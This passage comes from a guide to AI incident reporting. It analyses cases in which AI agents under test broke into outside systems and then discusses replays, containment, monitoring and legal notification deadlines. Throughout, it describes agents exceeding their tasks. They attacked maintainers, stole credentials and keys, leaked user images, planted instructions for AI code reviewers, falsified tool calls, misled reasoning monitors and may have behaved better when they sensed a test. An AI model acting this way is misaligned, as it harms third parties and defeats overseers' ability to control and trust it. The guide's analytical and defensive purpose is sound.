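The scenarios start after an agent has failed to solve the challenge honestly, so the 60% for Mythos 5 is not an estimate of how often it would misbehave in an ordinary test. In AISI's original runs, it misbehaved in nine out of 43, or 21%.

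Between them, the replays and scenarios tested some of AISI's original causes much better than others:

| Cause listed in August | What the experiments changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Nothing; the researchers lacked detailed information about training | Untested |
| Hard or misconfigured task | Nothing; every scenario began after failed attempts | Untested |
| Open internet and no live monitoring | Nothing | No replay needed; without internet access the agent could not have reached the maintainer |
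| No instruction against attacking outsiders | An explicit order not to attack the maintainers | Attack continued in 3 of 25 replays, down from 25 of 25 |

Testing the misconfigured task would be simple in principle. AISI could run the same challenge from the start in a sandbox without internet access, with the correct instructions and with the incorrect ones, and compare the results.

### Anthropic's assessment and the newer models

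Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on the same day. The two organisations shared transcripts and discussed their findings, but each did its own analysis. Anthropic also examined the other eight Mythos 5 runs. XenoSpectrum reports that in six of them the model repeatedly tried to guess the evaluation computer's password, and in five it tried to plant instructions for AI tools that might review its code.

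The password guessing seems to conflict with AISI's August statement that no agent had tried to attack its systems. Both accounts could be accurate if AISI regarded that computer as part of the exercise, but one of the reports should have explained this.

Anthropic considered the case about as serious as the malicious package, though Mythos 5 had strayed somewhat less from its task because it tried the permitted methods first. Both organisations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared and that newer models behaved much better. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, but AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they noticed they were being tested.

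AISI has good reason to be cautious, because the fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 could reflect better behaviour, better detection of tests, or both. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested for alignment (whether it would behave as intended) in only 2% of its scenario runs. Anthropic's later models did so much more often, and some could usually identify the test's purpose when asked. Until someone separates these two effects, a report should not list "we switched to a newer model" as a proven fix.

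### OpenAI's comparison with its commercial set-up

In preliminary tests after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI changed the agents' set-up. With the commercial instructions and harness, attempts to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold, according to its technical report.

This may be the most useful result in the OpenAI case, because it suggests an easy fix. But it is hard to assess, since OpenAI gives the ratio but not the number of runs or the rate in each condition. A fall from 50% to 0.5% would be far more reassuring than one from 1% to 0.01%, which would mean that attempts were already rare in the replays and that the test had not reproduced the incident. OpenAI also changed the instructions and the harness together, so readers cannot tell which of them mattered.

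Counting attempts can also mislead, because one persistent agent can make hundreds of them. A hundredfold drop could come from a few agents stopping. The number of runs with at least one attempt would be a better measure.

Any report that relies on replays should therefore give:

- the model, its version and the point in the run where the replays began;
- the exact wording or setting that changed, and everything else that differed from the incident;
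- the number of replays, and the number with the behaviour, both with and without the change;
- what counted as the behaviour, who or what classified the results, and how many a person checked;
- how often the model suspected a test or a simulation.

AISI's paper covers nearly all of this and includes the edited summary. The main gap is in the classification, because Opus 5 classified all the results and simulated the tools while also being one of the models under test. A published error rate from human checks would make the figures more convincing.

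### How many replays are enough?

Suppose AISI changes its instructions and then sees no out-of-scope actions in a series of new runs. If the change had no effect, a model that misbehaves with probability *p* would still produce *n* clean runs in a row with probability

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of 43 runs, or about 21%. At that rate, the chance that every replay is clean first falls below 5% at 13 runs, where (34/43)^13 ≈ 0.047. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which went out of scope in 1 of 35 runs, reaching that threshold takes 104 runs, where (34/35)^104 ≈ 0.049. Ten clean replays would therefore be mildly encouraging for Mythos 5 but almost uninformative for GPT-5.6 Sol.

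Even these numbers are optimistic, because the original rates are uncertain. Nine out of 43 is compatible with a true rate as low as 10%, in which case AISI would need 29 clean runs. One in 35 is compatible with anything from about 0.1% to 15%. Running a new series without the change as well is safer than relying on the rate from the incident.

Thirteen clean runs also show only that the change probably did something, not that it solved the problem. A change that halved Mythos 5's rate would produce 13 clean runs about 24% of the time. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, AISI would need 299 clean runs.

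An investigation needs fewer replays if they start closer to the harmful act. AISI's replays began just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, a point at which it nearly always went ahead, so 25 replays in each condition were enough to show a large effect. But such replays test whether an agent will stop, not why it started. When AISI's replays began, Mythos 5 had already created a working account and posted a misleading bug report. XenoSpectrum reports that recognising the harm early made an attack less likely, but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. If resources allow, an investigation should use two starting points, one before the agent chooses its target and one after.

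### When a replay can mislead, or can't happen

The results of a re-run can be distorted if the model notices the test. The model may behave better than it otherwise would because it suspects its conduct is being tested, or worse because it thinks its tools are simulated and expects no real harm. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its scenario runs that its tool results were fabricated, so AISI left it out of the main analysis of the incident replays. The figure was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for the other models.

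Discarding every run in which a model mentions a simulation would be a mistake, because Mythos 5 made such a statement about a real person in July. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. A report can give the rate of the behaviour both for all runs and for runs without such statements, so readers can see how much it changes.

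A replay also requires the original model. Companies that use a model through a supplier's service can't keep a copy, and the supplier may withdraw or update it before the investigation ends. The main model in the OpenAI incident was never public, and METR had to investigate without access to it. OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but a similar size or name doesn't make one model a good stand-in for another. For example, the rates for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 in AISI's scenarios differed by a factor of about 200. A company that expects to need replays should ask its supplier early to keep the exact version available.

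The agent's surroundings can be even harder to restore. GitHub has removed what the agents left behind, and nobody could ethically repeat the attack on the maintainer. Simulated tools avoid that problem but may leave out whatever influenced the agent. The OpenAI incident would be harder still to recreate because its agents were responding to one another. Investigators could show a single agent the messages it originally read, but the other agents would not react to anything new it did. That would test how the agent responds to a particular message, but not whether the group would have attacked Hugging Face without that message.

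## Stating the extent, the containment and the repairs

Readers outside the organisation often read these parts of a report first. A customer wants to know whether the agent reached their data, whether it has stopped, and what will prevent a repeat. Vague wording can make the answers sound better than the evidence supports.

### What the agent reached, read and took

"The agent accessed customer data" can mean several things. When the travel agent logged in to another customer's account, it was able to open everything there, including her passport details, but it may have read only the voucher balance. It changed the account by spending the voucher, and it may have copied data elsewhere. The report should state separately what the agent was able to open, what it read, what it changed and what it copied, because the customer has much more to worry about if it copied her passport details than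 if it never opened them.

The table sorts the findings about Hugging Face in OpenAI's technical report in this way.

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Which systems did agents reach? | They ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, fully controlled at least one production machine, and gained administrator-level access to a cluster |
| What did they read? | Production credentials, some rows of private datasets and other "limited internal data" |
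| What did they take? | Four private code repositories, a 731 MB private file from a user's account and a 16 MB private archive |
| What did they change? | They edited a private code repository, but the edit never reached the product |
| Who else could have seen the data? | Agents put some of it in public repositories, in places encrypted |
| Which third parties did they involve? | At least the owner of an account on a storage platform and a customer of Modal |

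Writers can easily forget to ask who else could have seen the data. An agent may take a file only to solve its test, but if it puts the file in a public place, the victim also has to consider anyone who might have downloaded it.

A report should give a number alongside words such as "limited". The Record reported that Hugging Face described a "limited set" of internal datasets in its first notice, when an exact figure may not have been available. By late August, the two companies could probably have counted them. A report should also specify the kind of access, because an intruder who can only read a cluster is much less dangerous than one who can change it. OpenAI's report first describes the access to one cluster as equivalent to an administrator's, and only later adds that it was "read-only".

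A clear report would give separate figures for the organisations an agent scanned, those that ran its code and those it broke into, because the number of victims depends on which of these the writer counts. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had gained access to the systems of three organisations, one of them a security company. In one incident, 15 real systems downloaded and ran a malicious package that Mythos 5 had published. Only one of the 15 is known to have belonged to the security company, and Anthropic does not say who owned the other 14. In another incident, a model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one.

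### "No evidence of harm"

OpenAI confirmed that its agents replaced a trusted software image in Artifactory's cache with one they controlled, but it "found no evidence" that any other workload had run the replacement. That finding is much less reassuring if the machines' records of the images they loaded had gaps, and OpenAI doesn't say which records it checked.

How much a failed search proves depends on its chance of succeeding. Let *p* be the probability of harm before the search, and *s* the chance that the search would find the harm if it existed. When the search finds nothing, the probability of harm falls to

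*p*(1 − *s*) ÷ (1 − *ps*).

Suppose the travel company thinks there is a 20% chance that its agent opened other customers' accounts (the figures here are invented). If its logs would show 90% of such cases, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance to about 2%. If they would show only 30%, the chance is still about 15%. The company could write "we found no evidence" in both cases.

A better sentence would be: "The airline's logs record every login from our network. We checked them for 1 to 31 July and found no other account." If the company has lost the logs for the first week, it should say that too.

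AISI was careful to write that its investigations "have not evidenced any resulting real-world harm", but it also wrote that some actions had a limited effect on the real world. Readers have to infer that AISI does not count this effect as harm. Creating fake accounts and taking up a volunteer maintainer's time with deception are arguably harms, if small ones. Describing the effects and letting readers decide what to call them would have been clearer.

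Flat denials need even stronger evidence, and readers can easily apply them too broadly. In August OpenAI wrote that the activity in the Hugging Face incident "had no impact on OpenAI's customer data". On 25 September it disclosed that its agents had posted images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites. The two statements are consistent because the first covers only one incident, but anyone who remembered it as a general assurance would have been wrong.

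### Anthropic's look-back review

After a breach, an organisation has to consider whether the same thing has happened before without anyone noticing. A look-back review is a search of past runs for such cases.

Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face breach. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day and had identified three incidents by the next day. The following Monday it notified the organisations, and neither of the two it reached had noticed the activity. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found unauthorised access in six, four of them against the same company.

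On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's systems after it was unable to abandon its task. The July review had missed this incident because it covered only runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. Staff discovered in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, that another set of runs also had internet access.

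The incidents happened when Anthropic was wrong about which tests were connected to the internet, and a review that relies on the same information can repeat the error. It is safer to choose which runs to review using the network logs, or to include runs that should have been offline.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including tests unrelated to hacking and records from training. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious.

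Finding all four is a useful but weak check. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic knew what the four looked like when it designed the search. Reading a random sample of the 472 million transcripts that the first scan set aside wouldn't help much either, since even if 3,000 sampled transcripts were clean, the scan could still have missed 472,000 cases. A better test would be to hide altered copies of known incidents among the transcripts and report how many the search finds.

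The phrase "similar or worse severity" also leaves out less severe cases. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic acknowledged that models had used various sandbox misconfigurations, though without compromising any outside system. Two days later, the US congressman Greg Casar complained in a letter that Anthropic had not answered a question about how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their containers in the past year. Casar (2026) wanted a total, which a list of the most serious cases can't provide.

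### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By 31 August it described them as a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. On 9 September it withdrew much of the July explanation, writing that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed", because it had based those claims only on what Claude wrote in its reasoning.

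The misconfiguration is still part of the explanation, and Anthropic still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been offline. But it no longer treats the models' mistaken belief that they were in a simulation as innocent. When it edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make this less plausible, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

In July, Anthropic stressed that its newest model, an internal research model, had stopped once it realised that its target was real, and treated this as a reason for optimism. When Anthropic re-ran the model in September from points in the original transcript, it continued the attack in most of the re-runs, so the original decision to stop may have been luck.

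Anthropic deserves credit for publishing all this, but it could have avoided some of it. An early report doesn't have to explain why an incident happened, so in July Anthropic could have written that the models *said* they were in a simulation, and that it had not yet tested whether this explained their actions.

### OpenAI's growing count

OpenAI's review of its past runs has taken much longer. The company did not initially disclose that its agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, and Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that it confirmed this only after a Reuters story. According to PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*, six groups of outside investigators found more than ten other websites that agents had used to communicate. OpenAI had not disclosed any of them.

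On 16 September OpenAI announced six more incidents and a new internal process for reporting such problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). A person briefed on the review told Reuters that OpenAI had found roughly two dozen incidents by then. The number was still rising as staff went through the logs, according to the Reuters story, which The Jerusalem Post carried as *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*.

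The 25 September disclosure covered 53 cases in which agents posted ChatGPT users' images online. Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* that the links were unlisted and that the images came from users who had not opted out of having their data used for training. Hosting companies had removed most of the images, but some were still public. OpenAI would not tell Reuters when the agents had posted the images or whether they showed real people, the two facts a worried user would most want to know.

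On the same day, OpenAI said it had notified "dozens" of third parties. A week later it said it had notified more than 100 organisations. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, that figure covered notices sent by 26 September. The two figures may be consistent, but the first gave readers a much milder impression. On 16 October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents. It rated two of them "critical", and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that OpenAI had taken months to discover or disclose them.

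These numbers can't be added together, because an incident may involve many agents and several organisations, and one organisation may appear in several incidents. During a long review, a company should publish a running table showing the date, incidents found, incidents disclosed, organisations notified and share of records searched. Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) puts the size of the task at roughly 50 petabytes of data. Nobody can tell whether the count is nearly final without knowing how much of that data OpenAI has searched.

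### Issuing dated corrections

A correction should give the date, the old statement, the new one and the reason for the change. It should appear on the original page as well as in any new document, because people will keep finding and quoting the original. Anthropic's July post has a dated correction of a small error, the name of the test in which the OpenAI incident occurred. OpenAI added an update to its first announcement, dated 29 July, to describe the work of its outside advisers.

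Larger changes need the same treatment. The table shows how a single correction log for Anthropic's July post might look.

| Date | July statement | Correction | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August | Wrong name for the test in the OpenAI incident | Right name | Error |
| 9 September | Three incidents, the earliest in April | Four, the earliest in January | First search missed some connected runs |
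| 9 September | Opus 4.7 gained access to a database with several hundred rows | It also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Fuller account of the harm |
| 9 September | Closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure | Biased reasoning and recklessness also contributed | Re-runs and closer analysis |
| 9 September | Newest model stopped when it saw the target was real | It may have stopped by luck | It continued in most re-runs |

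The correction about Opus 4.7 matters most to the victim, which may need to restore the deleted records from a backup. "Obtained access to a database" doesn't make clear whether the model took or destroyed anything. Anthropic mentions the deletion in a summary graphic, where it would be easy to miss.

### Containment, with times

A report can fairly call an incident contained once the agent can no longer act, its access no longer works, and nothing it left behind can restart the activity. These conditions may be met days apart, so the report needs to give a time for each.

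AISI stopped all its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert on 28 July. It also disabled internal access to its most capable models. The response was fast, but the agents had been acting outside the test since 25 July. A report should therefore give both the time from the alert to containment and the time the agents had been acting outside the test before the alert.

AISI then worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there. This was a courtesy to GitHub's users, but it was also part of containment, because agents in later runs had already found and used accounts that an earlier agent left behind.

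Containment took OpenAI longer, partly because it had far more to shut down. The table lists the main steps in OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 July, 17:37 UTC | Responders begin stopping the test's active runs |
| 20 July, first hours | They end six workloads that agents had created, disable 311 Artifactory repositories used for messages and remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created |
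| 20 July | They block the test from starting again and sharply reduce the research sandboxes' network access |
| 23 July | Teams report that they have shut down all workloads using the research model's family, and OpenAI locks the models' weights |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | It finds another saved version from the same family and shuts it down |

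The entry for 29 July means that the shutdown reported on 23 July was incomplete. OpenAI was right to include it, and describes the version as little used. It is less clear what OpenAI still had to stop on 25 July if all the workloads had ended on 23 July. That step may have covered the derived models, but OpenAI should have explained what it covered. A list of every saved version, with its location and the time it stopped running, would have prevented this confusion and might have helped staff find the last version sooner.

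Stopping a run doesn't cancel the credentials its agents have stolen. On 13 July agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign administrators' passes. The key was still in Artifactory's cache on 19 July, when agents running a different internal model found it and used it to become administrators again. A containment section should therefore list each credential that agents obtained and when it stopped working. OpenAI does not say whether or when it replaced the 956 secrets that agents read that day.

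Hugging Face cut the agents' network access on 13 July, forced them out of the Modal sandbox, replaced stolen credentials and told users to replace theirs. These steps could not stop agents from running at OpenAI, where responders first intervened six days later. A victim can report that it has removed the intruder, but whether the attack is over depends on whoever operates the agents.

A report should credit outside parties for any containment they did. In Anthropic's case, PyPI, the public registry of Python software, did part of it. Its security systems automatically removed the malicious package after about an hour online. Anthropic learned of the incident only during its review.

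The section should also state what has restarted and on what conditions. Anthropic did this well on 31 August, when it reported that its internal and external cybersecurity tests were running again with new safeguards, most reinforcement learning had resumed, and some high-risk training environments were still paused pending a manual review or an updated monitor.

### What a good action item contains

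"Improve sandbox security" is a poor action item because nobody can tell when it is finished. A useful one has an owner, a date, a test of completion and the cause it addresses. The travel company might write:

| Action | Cause | Owner | Due | Test of completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give each run a new browser | Browsers kept other customers' passwords | Head of browser team | 14 August | Staff save a fake password in one run, and agents in the next 100 can't find it |
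| Tell the agent it may finish without a booking | No seat met the price limit | Product manager | 7 August | In 100 replays with no affordable seat, the agent never uses another account |
| Alert staff when an agent logs in as the wrong customer | Nobody monitored logins | Head of security | 21 August | A staged login on a Sunday reaches the on-call engineer within 15 minutes |

The test should check whether the repair works rather than whether someone carried it out. "We installed the alert" would be true even if the alert went to an inbox that nobody reads at weekends.

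Linking each action to a cause also shows which causes have no action. Anthropic's new requirements for outside testers closely match its incidents. Testers must verify before every test that the sandbox is offline, which addresses the misconfiguration, and should confirm that the task is solvable. They should also write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim that the agent has no internet access may be false. Anthropic doesn't name an owner or say how it will check that testers comply.

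AISI's plans are shorter. It is building finer network controls and real-time monitoring, and auditing past tests. It will also require staff to justify internet access for each test. This requirement most needs an owner, because AISI's explanation was that it had not revisited an earlier decision quickly enough.

### OpenAI's plan of action

OpenAI's technical report contains six lists headed "Changes made", but many of the entries describe changes that OpenAI had not finished making. The table sorts the 21 entries by their wording.

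| Status | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Done | 5 | High-risk code must run in virtual machines; technical controls block high-risk workloads from the open internet |
| Partly done | 2 | Monitoring of models' reasoning now covers frontier models' training and tests, but not yet every workload with tools; serious alerts page staff at any hour, but automatic shutdown is unfinished |
| Under way | 11 | OpenAI "is developing" tools to halt tests across the company; it is adding sensors to its machines |
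| Planned | 3 | OpenAI "will identify" which teams must join a response; a protocol will settle who can pause or restart activity |

Some of these judgements are debatable, because "is required" could describe a rule that staff have written but not yet enforced. Even on a generous reading, OpenAI presents only a third of the entries as wholly or partly complete. The tool for halting tests appears in two of the lists, so there are 20 distinct changes.

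All five finished entries concern networks and sandboxes, while all four entries on escalation and decision-making are still under way or planned. The finished repairs are important, but the most troubling cause was that staff saw warnings and the information didn't reach the people who let testing resume. This order may be reasonable, since a company can block a network faster than it can reorganise how teams work together. But readers can't tell from the heading that in late August OpenAI had made less progress on the human part of the problem.

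OpenAI lists 13 more measures for alignment, but not under the heading "Changes made". They include rewarding models for honesty and setting thresholds for intervening in a training run. Most begin with words such as "expanding" or "improving", which could describe work at any stage. None of the 34 entries has a completion date or a named owner.

One of the finished entries shows why a test of completion matters. High-risk workloads can't reach the open internet but may still use a "cached internet-access service" for certain tasks. In May, agents used OpenAI's existing service of this type, WebCache, to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay to other websites. OpenAI doesn't say how the permitted service differs from WebCache. For a convincing test, OpenAI could have an agent try to write to an outside site through the permitted service, then publish the result.

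### Would the new monitoring have given a day's warning?

Outsiders could in principle check OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems".

The claim depends on what counts as the breach. If the breach was the first disclosure of internal data, at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, the page must have come before 04:38 on 10 July. That is about five hours before agents found the working Hugging Face credentials, so something earlier must have triggered the page, such as the agents' return to the internet on 8 July. If the breach was the first command on a Hugging Face server, at 16:07 on 11 July, the discovery of the credentials would have been early enough to trigger the page. OpenAI refers only to "the initial relevant activity".

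The claim is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about getting round restrictions and did so for days. To support it, OpenAI would need to run the monitor on the saved transcripts in time order, without showing it anything that happened later, and publish:

- the time of the first page, the run that caused it and the text or action the monitor flagged;
- whether staff had adjusted the monitor after studying these transcripts;
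- how often it pages staff about runs that stay within their task;
- how it performs on other incidents, such as the agents' activity in May and June.

The number of false alarms matters because nearly every agent in these hacking tests writes about breaking into something. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 runs, staff would receive 200 false alarms. OpenAI expects teams to pause an activity if they can't rule it a false alarm within 30 minutes, so 200 could take up to 100 hours to investigate. Under that pressure, staff might start dismissing alerts quickly, possibly including the real one.

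A team that adjusts its monitor after reading the transcripts can easily make it catch the agents in those transcripts. The monitor's performance on incidents the team had not studied would be a better guide to how it will handle the next breach. OpenAI has found many such incidents since August, so it now has the material for this test.

Anthropic has published something closer to the evidence needed, reporting how several of its safeguards performed when run on its three July incidents. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the classifiers on one of its commercial models would have blocked all three incidents. The classifiers that check autonomous actions in its coding tool would have blocked two of them. The new monitors that read models' reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning misled them. OpenAI's claim rests on a monitor that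 also examines reasoning, so OpenAI should report whether any of its agents misled that monitor in the same way.

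## Notification deadlines and what may be withheld

An organisation often has to report a breach weeks before it can explain what happened. The table lists the main reporting rules as they stood in early December 2026. Lawmakers wrote the older rules with human intruders in mind.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Required content |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 (EU) | An organisation learns of a breach of personal data it is responsible for, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours to the data protection authority; without undue delay to the people affected if the risk to them is high | Kind of breach, approximate numbers of people and records, a contact, likely consequences, measures taken |
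| NIS2, Article 23 (EU, through national laws) | An organisation in a listed sector, such as energy or cloud computing, learns of a significant incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a notification, one more month for a final report | Whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act and effects across borders; then severity, impact and indicators of compromise; finally the likely cause and the repairs |
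| AI Act, Article 73 (EU, high-risk rules postponed) | A provider links its high-risk AI system to a serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | An initial report, which may be incomplete; later a risk assessment and corrective action |
| AI Act, Article 55 (EU) | A serious incident involves one of the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay | Relevant information and possible corrective measures |
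| EU code of practice (signatories only) | A developer learns that its model was involved in a serious incident | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Dates, harm, chain of events, model and response; root cause analysis can follow |
| SB 53 (California) | A developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, whether it involved internal use |
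| RAISE Act (New York, from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident, defined as in California | 72 hours | Close to California's |
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 (US) | A listed company decides that a cybersecurity incident is material to investors | Four business days | Nature, scope, timing and likely impact on the company |
| CIRCIA (US, not yet in force) | A critical infrastructure organisation reasonably believes that a covered incident occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours after paying a ransom | The final rule will settle this |

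CIRCIA became law in 2022 but needs a final rule before it binds anyone. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the rule was still under White House review on 10 November. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, though others can do so voluntarily. The GDPR deadline may also change, since the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend it to 96 hours and limit it to high-risk breaches, so a writer should check the current text.

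The event that starts the reporting period can matter more than the period's length. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts 15 days from the day the developer discovers the incident. A California Assembly analysis of the bill described the limit as 15 days from the incident itself, but the statute takes precedence. If agents broke in on 11 July and staff found out on 20 July, the report would be due on 4 August under the statute and on 26 July under the analysis.

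The AI Act has two reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. An amendment in force since July postponed the rules for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so Article 73 has little to apply to yet. Article 55 has applied to developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. It doesn't set a deadline in days, but developers who sign the code of practice accept specific deadlines. OpenAI has signed the whole code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers covered by Article 55 up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

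### A breach discovered on 20 July

Suppose a company learns at noon UTC on Monday 20 July that its agents have broken into another firm. It has European customers, US shareholders and a signature on the EU code. Most of the agents ran an unreleased research model, and a few ran a model the company sells. Under the current rules, its calendar would look like this:

| Rule | Due | Does the clock start? |
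|---|---|---|
| NIS2 warning | Tuesday 21 July, noon | Doubtful; it depends on the company's sector and on whether the incident is significant |
| GDPR | Thursday 23 July, noon | Yes, if the agents also exposed personal data the company was responsible for; the victim has its own clock |
| SEC Form 8-K | Friday 24 July, if the company decides on 20 July that the incident is material | Doubtful; the incident must also have put the company's own systems or data at risk |
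| EU code of practice | Saturday 25 July | Arguable for the model on sale, doubtful for the research model |
| SB 53 | Tuesday 4 August | Probably not |
| AI Act, Article 73 | None | No; this is not a high-risk system |
| RAISE Act and CIRCIA | None | No; neither is in force |

A victim organisation's GDPR reporting deadline runs from when it becomes aware of the breach, which may be when the operator calls. Anthropic alerted two organisations on 27 July. If the models had exposed Europeans' personal data held by either one, that organisation would have had until 30 July to report the breach. An operator that delays its call by a week to finish its investigation also delays any warning to the people whose data its agents took.

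The European rules are hardest to apply to the research model. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters argues that the breach probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model goes on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reaches a similar conclusion about Article 55.

The stronger argument against applying the exemption is that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI sells a version of that model, and a company can't rely on the exemption for a model that is already on the market. According to OpenAI, one GPT-5.6 agent ran code on a Hugging Face production server and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. A weaker argument is that the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and the agents reached the real world. However, the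 Act uses that phrase for tests that a company plans to run outside the laboratory, and OpenAI meant to keep its agents in a sandbox.

The incident must also be serious. Draft guidance on Article 73 from the European Commission (2025) lists unexpected behaviour as an example of a malfunction, but the malfunction must also have caused, or be likely to have caused, one of the serious harms in the Act, such as serious harm to property or a breach of fundamental rights. It is debatable whether copying four code repositories qualifies.

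California's law can cover a model that nobody outside the company has used, because it defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. But most of its categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The one category that might fit a breach without such harm is a model deceiving its developer to get round its controls "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

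METR found that agents had falsified tool calls, which could count as deception under California's AI safety law. The law excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it, but OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, so the exclusion may not apply. OpenAI could still argue that the falsifications were minor and didn't increase the risk of a catastrophe. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the OpenAI breach fell outside the law and that Scott Wiener, the bill's author, considers this a mistake. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the company has asked the state to strengthen the law.

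A regulator could also dispute the starting date. OpenAI's responders knew by 27 June that agents were using Artifactory to reach other systems. If that activity had qualified under SB 53, the 15 days would have ended on 12 July, before Hugging Face announced anything. The report should therefore state who learned each important fact, and when, rather than give one "date of discovery".

When it is unclear whether a rule applies, filing is usually safer. The company can state that it is reporting voluntarily and does not concede that the rule applies. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. OpenAI has filed an EU report about the German wiki that its agents took over, where they wrote roughly 18,000 posts. Nobody has explained which duty OpenAI filed it under, and the Commission would not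 tell reporters when it received the report. The Next Web points out that there is no obvious deadline for reporting misbehaviour that causes no measurable harm.

### What an early notice can say

Most of these rules allow staged reporting. GDPR lets an organisation supply information in phases. Signatories of the EU code send updates at least every four weeks while an incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Californian developers can amend their first report, and a listed company can file an amended 8-K when it learns details missing from the original.

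An early notice should give people what they need in order to act, without guessing at the rest. The company in the example could write to the victim on 20 July:

> At noon UTC today we found that AI agents in one of our tests had entered your systems with stolen credentials. The earliest access we have found was on 11 July. We have stopped the test. Please replace the credentials on the attached list and keep all logs from 1 July. We do not yet know what the agents copied, or whether agents in other tests were involved. We will write again by noon tomorrow.

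Each later stage can include more:

| Stage | What to include | What to leave for later |
|---|---|---|
| First day | Confirmed access, time of discovery, urgent steps, what is unknown, time of the next update | Causes, motives, total number of victims |
| First weeks | Systems and data affected, containment times, indicators of compromise, corrections | "No evidence" of harm, unless staff have completed a search that could have found it |
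| Final report | Causes with levels of confidence, effects on victims, repairs and their status | Only what the company has a stated reason to withhold |

Hugging Face's first notice stayed within these limits. Anthropic's July post did not, because it explained the incidents by what its models believed.

Careless reassurance can also break the law. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. While a developer is still investigating, saying so is easier to defend than claiming that its systems contained the risk.

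Some forms include questions that don't fit incidents involving AI agents. The NIS2 warning must indicate whether the organisation suspects an unlawful or malicious act. A victim that sees an unknown intruder should answer yes. An operator whose agent exceeded its task could write that the access was unauthorised and that no person is known to have directed it. CISA's updated form has questions about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider threat. A victim can choose hacking and mention any signs of an agent in the description.

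### Telling the victim and the software's maker

None of the rules in the table clearly requires an operator to notify an organisation breached by its agents. They mostly direct notices to authorities, investors, or the company's own customers. This omission is serious because the victim can replace credentials and search its logs far sooner than an authority could arrange it. The operator should contact the victim first, even if it is unsure that its agents were responsible. OpenAI did this on 20 July when it asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials it had found, before the companies had established the link.

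The two companies should then agree on the facts they share, such as times and account names, and on when each will publish. The victim should not have to approve the operator's explanation of the causes. If they disagree, they can publish both versions.

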